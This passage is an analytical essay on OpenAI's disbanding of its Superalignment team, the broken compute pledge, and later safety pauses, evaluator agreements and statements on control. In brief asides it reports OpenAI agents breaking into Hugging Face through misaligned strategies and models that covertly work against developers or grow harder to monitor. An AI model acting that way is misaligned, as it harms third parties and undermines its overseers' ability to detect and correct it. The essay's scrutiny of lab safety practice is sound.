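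Murati also doesn't fit a division of OpenAI into worried researchers and unworried managers. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites an Atlantic article reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". She helped to turn down the team's requests, but she seems to have cared who would be in charge when AGI arrived. She may have been objecting to Altman's management rather than worrying about misaligned machines. Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, so the division also existed within the leadership.

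### Whether OpenAI replaced the team

OpenAI gave Leike's role to John Schulman, who also took the problem seriously. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* reports that he thought AGI was possible within two or three years, and that he thought OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment if AGI came much sooner than expected, until it knew it could handle the system safely.

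Schulman's views count against an explanation that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, offered at the time. LeCun thought that people who share an exaggerated fear push each other towards more extreme beliefs until their employer sidelines them and they leave. On this view, management had correctly noticed that the danger was overestimated and had cut the budget accordingly. But managers who believed this would have had little reason to choose Schulman. He left within about three months, Fortune (2024) reported.

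By April 2026 OpenAI again had a substantial alignment team, according to a member of the team who posts as roon. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called it "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He said the team looked for deceptive behaviour, worked on getting models to confess, and supervised their written reasoning. He considered this work as much about existential safety as the original team's had been. He also said that when a specific team dissolves, the reason usually has more to do with the people than with the team's function.

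If he is right, OpenAI abandoned a team and a promise but kept working on the subject. He was defending his employer, though, and he compared his team only with OpenAI's other research programmes. A programme could have more chips than most of the others and still have a small share of the company's total.

Other OpenAI staff made the work sound less important. When the New Yorker's reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." Mowshowitz had some sympathy for the representative because "existential safety" isn't a standard term, but he thought anyone in that job should know what it means. Altman told the same reporters that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

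### "Always fake"

Mowshowitz's verdict that superalignment was "always fake" is strongest as a claim about the promise. OpenAI came up with the pledge on its own, and people relied on it when they decided where to work. Circumstances then stayed much the same, the compute didn't arrive, and an executive said the commitment had never been realistic. The argument holds even if nobody lied in July 2023, because a company misleads people when it promises something potentially worth a billion dollars without working out whether it can deliver. OpenAI could answer that circumstances did change, because its products needed more and more chips. That answer is weaker because OpenAI had promised a share of the compute it already had, not of future capacity.

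Mowshowitz also uses "fake" in another sense. He thinks OpenAI's alignment research mostly improves current models in the hope that the methods will carry over to smarter ones, and he never considered this a viable route to aligning a superintelligence. He is criticizing a research strategy that Leike and his team could have pursued in good faith, and he accepts that OpenAI does real and useful alignment work. His argument about the research is therefore little evidence of whether anyone was sincere, unlike his argument about the pledge, which is good evidence about OpenAI's leaders.

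Leike later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", the most direct comment on it from any former member of the team. Another episode in the New Yorker's account supports this view. In February 2024 the staff learned from the press that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. He told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it. Management evidently valued the safety teams' approval even while the Superalignment team was struggling to get chips.

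### Salib's argument from the resignations

A few days after OpenAI disbanded the team, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, considered the possible reasons by process of elimination in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*.

- The work might have become unnecessary, because OpenAI had solved the problem or had learned that its systems would never be dangerous. In that case Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, and would have had no reason to leave.
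- People inside OpenAI might have reasonably disagreed about the risk. But ten months earlier the company had described a threat to humanity's existence, and its chief scientist still saw one. Salib thought it wildly irresponsible to close the team on the strength of ten months' learning.
- The warnings might have been a performance all along. Salib found this implausible, because companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger, and telling customers that your product may kill them and everyone they know is not normal marketing.

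That left two possibilities: the people who had left were deluded, or OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously and was beginning to act like a normal company. He thought the resignations were strong evidence for the second because the researchers had given up so much by leaving. OpenAI had the best models to study and enormous resources, so a researcher who feared AI would leave only after concluding that the company no longer supported the work.

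Salib's point about marketing is less persuasive than it looks, because customers weren't OpenAI's only audience. The company also had to attract a small number of very good researchers, many of whom already worried about AI. A frank warning and a fifth of the compute would have made OpenAI a more attractive place for them to work. According to the New Yorker, some of OpenAI's early programmers took large pay cuts to work for a nonprofit that put safety first. Mowshowitz argues that this reputation for safety was perhaps the main thing that got the company started.

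But the announcement was easier to check than a recruiting slogan needed to be. It gave a percentage, a deadline and two named leaders, and critics have used the percentage and the deadline against OpenAI ever since. I suspect that the people who wrote the announcement meant it, and that at least some of those who approved it liked that it would help with hiring.

Resigning also meant giving up less than Salib assumed. Leike went on to lead a team at Anthropic, which had capable models, so he could continue the research. His departure is still good evidence that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence about what the remaining leaders believed. They may have taken the risk seriously and disagreed with Leike about how to reduce it, a possibility Salib doesn't list.

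### OpenAI's case for learning from deployment

OpenAI made that case in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025. The company wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a moment when toy systems suddenly became world-changing. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to practise for the moment and to treat current systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI had when it held back GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and releasing models helps safety.

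This would be a respectable reason to close a separate team. A group working on the latest model can observe how it fails, while one preparing for systems that don't exist yet has to guess. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It isn't clear that any amount of theorizing in 2023 would have produced the same tests.

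OpenAI also didn't claim to have solved the older problem. It still listed scalable oversight among its research areas and wrote that using greater intelligence to align a superintelligence was "not yet proven".

A later conversion to gradual progress can't explain why OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, because the company held that view before it created the team. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, said that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that the best approach was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI created the team five months later, so it evidently thought then that it needed both the team and gradual progress. Altman and Brockman's call for "a very tight feedback loop" in May 2024 repeated the earlier policy.

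Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 post. He also thought the post favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects more fundamentally that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should not build it until they know how to prevent that. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. OpenAI had allowed for this in February 2023, when it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

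Even survivable failures can be hard to interpret. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood its agents' break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The damage in that case was plain, whereas the Superalignment team had worried about failures that people wouldn't notice at all.

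### What OpenAI has since funded, said and paused

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting to support work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". This is similar to the argument of July 2023, and OpenAI would be unlikely to make it if it thought the problem was imaginary.

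The sum is small. A month later the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, more than 130 times as much. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the money would go to health and life sciences and to softening the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. The article doesn't mention alignment research. Grants aren't a full measure of OpenAI's effort, since it does most of its alignment work in-house and hasn't published what that costs.

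OpenAI's statements grew more urgent during 2026. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had already called it obvious that no one should deploy a superintelligence until its developers could reliably align and control it. In September 2026 Altman called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable", as Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further than the company had in 2023. It proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. It also said that models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable.

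Statements are easy to make, and OpenAI may have made this one with a competitor in mind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI published the statement hours after Anthropic's chief executive had presented proposals for legislation. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits. It proposed to base them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its published figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

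The pauses of 2026 are better evidence because they delayed OpenAI's own work. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

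These measures are hard to explain if safety was only a recruiting message. They fit better with a company that makes sacrifices for safety once a failure threatens its business, and the August pause did follow the break-in at Hugging Face. But Constantin says OpenAI also paused because it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability. If so, it slowed down partly to prevent harm that hadn't happened yet. Even so, Astra existed and had just produced alarming test results. In its 2023 pledge, OpenAI committed to giving up chips for the sake of systems nobody had built, and none of its pauses since then shows that it would do so.

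A newer promise gives some idea of whether OpenAI's habits have changed. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to have independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but said they got less access than Altman had promised. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

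As with the compute, a broad promise had become a narrower one, but this time outsiders will be able to see some of what OpenAI delivers. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because OpenAI dislikes them. The work resembles the Superalignment team's plan to find out whether its checks would catch a deceptive model.

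### Whether other labs kept their commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a central pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. The company said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Any lab could give the reason, which is that a company that stops alone loses ground to competitors and may not make the world any safer. OpenAI made a similar point in November when it argued that shared standards would keep the more cautious labs from falling behind. Such a promise is easy to make while the danger is distant but becomes hard to keep just when it starts to matter, so leaders can break it even if they believe in the danger throughout.

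Anthropic rewrote a published policy, so readers could compare the old version with the new one, whereas OpenAI never announced that it had changed its compute pledge, and told senators in 2024 that it was keeping the pledge. Anthropic has also taken costly steps. According to InfoCom, it delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and said that safety incidents had nothing to do with the decision. Competition can therefore explain why OpenAI didn't deliver the compute, but not why it was so vague about it.

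### Why the pledge says little about the technical claim

OpenAI claimed in July 2023 that methods that depend on human supervision would fail on systems much smarter than people. Whether that is true depends on how people judge work they can't follow and how models generalize from those judgements. OpenAI's failure to keep its promise is some evidence about the company but almost none about whether its claim is true.

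The broken promise would be evidence against the claim only if OpenAI was more likely to break it if the claim was false. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had a 70 per cent chance of breaking the promise if the problem was real and an 80 per cent chance if it wasn't. Someone who initially gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true should lower that to about 47 per cent on learning that OpenAI had broken the promise.

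A bigger change of view would make sense if executives had withheld the chips because they had privately learned that the problem was easy, but nothing in the record suggests this. Leike left saying that the problem was hard, Schulman took over while talking about slowing down, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models were becoming harder to monitor. Likewise, the researchers' sincerity doesn't show that they were right, since people can resign over a mistaken belief. Better evidence comes from experiments such as the team's test on reward modelling, the task on which weak supervision worked worst.
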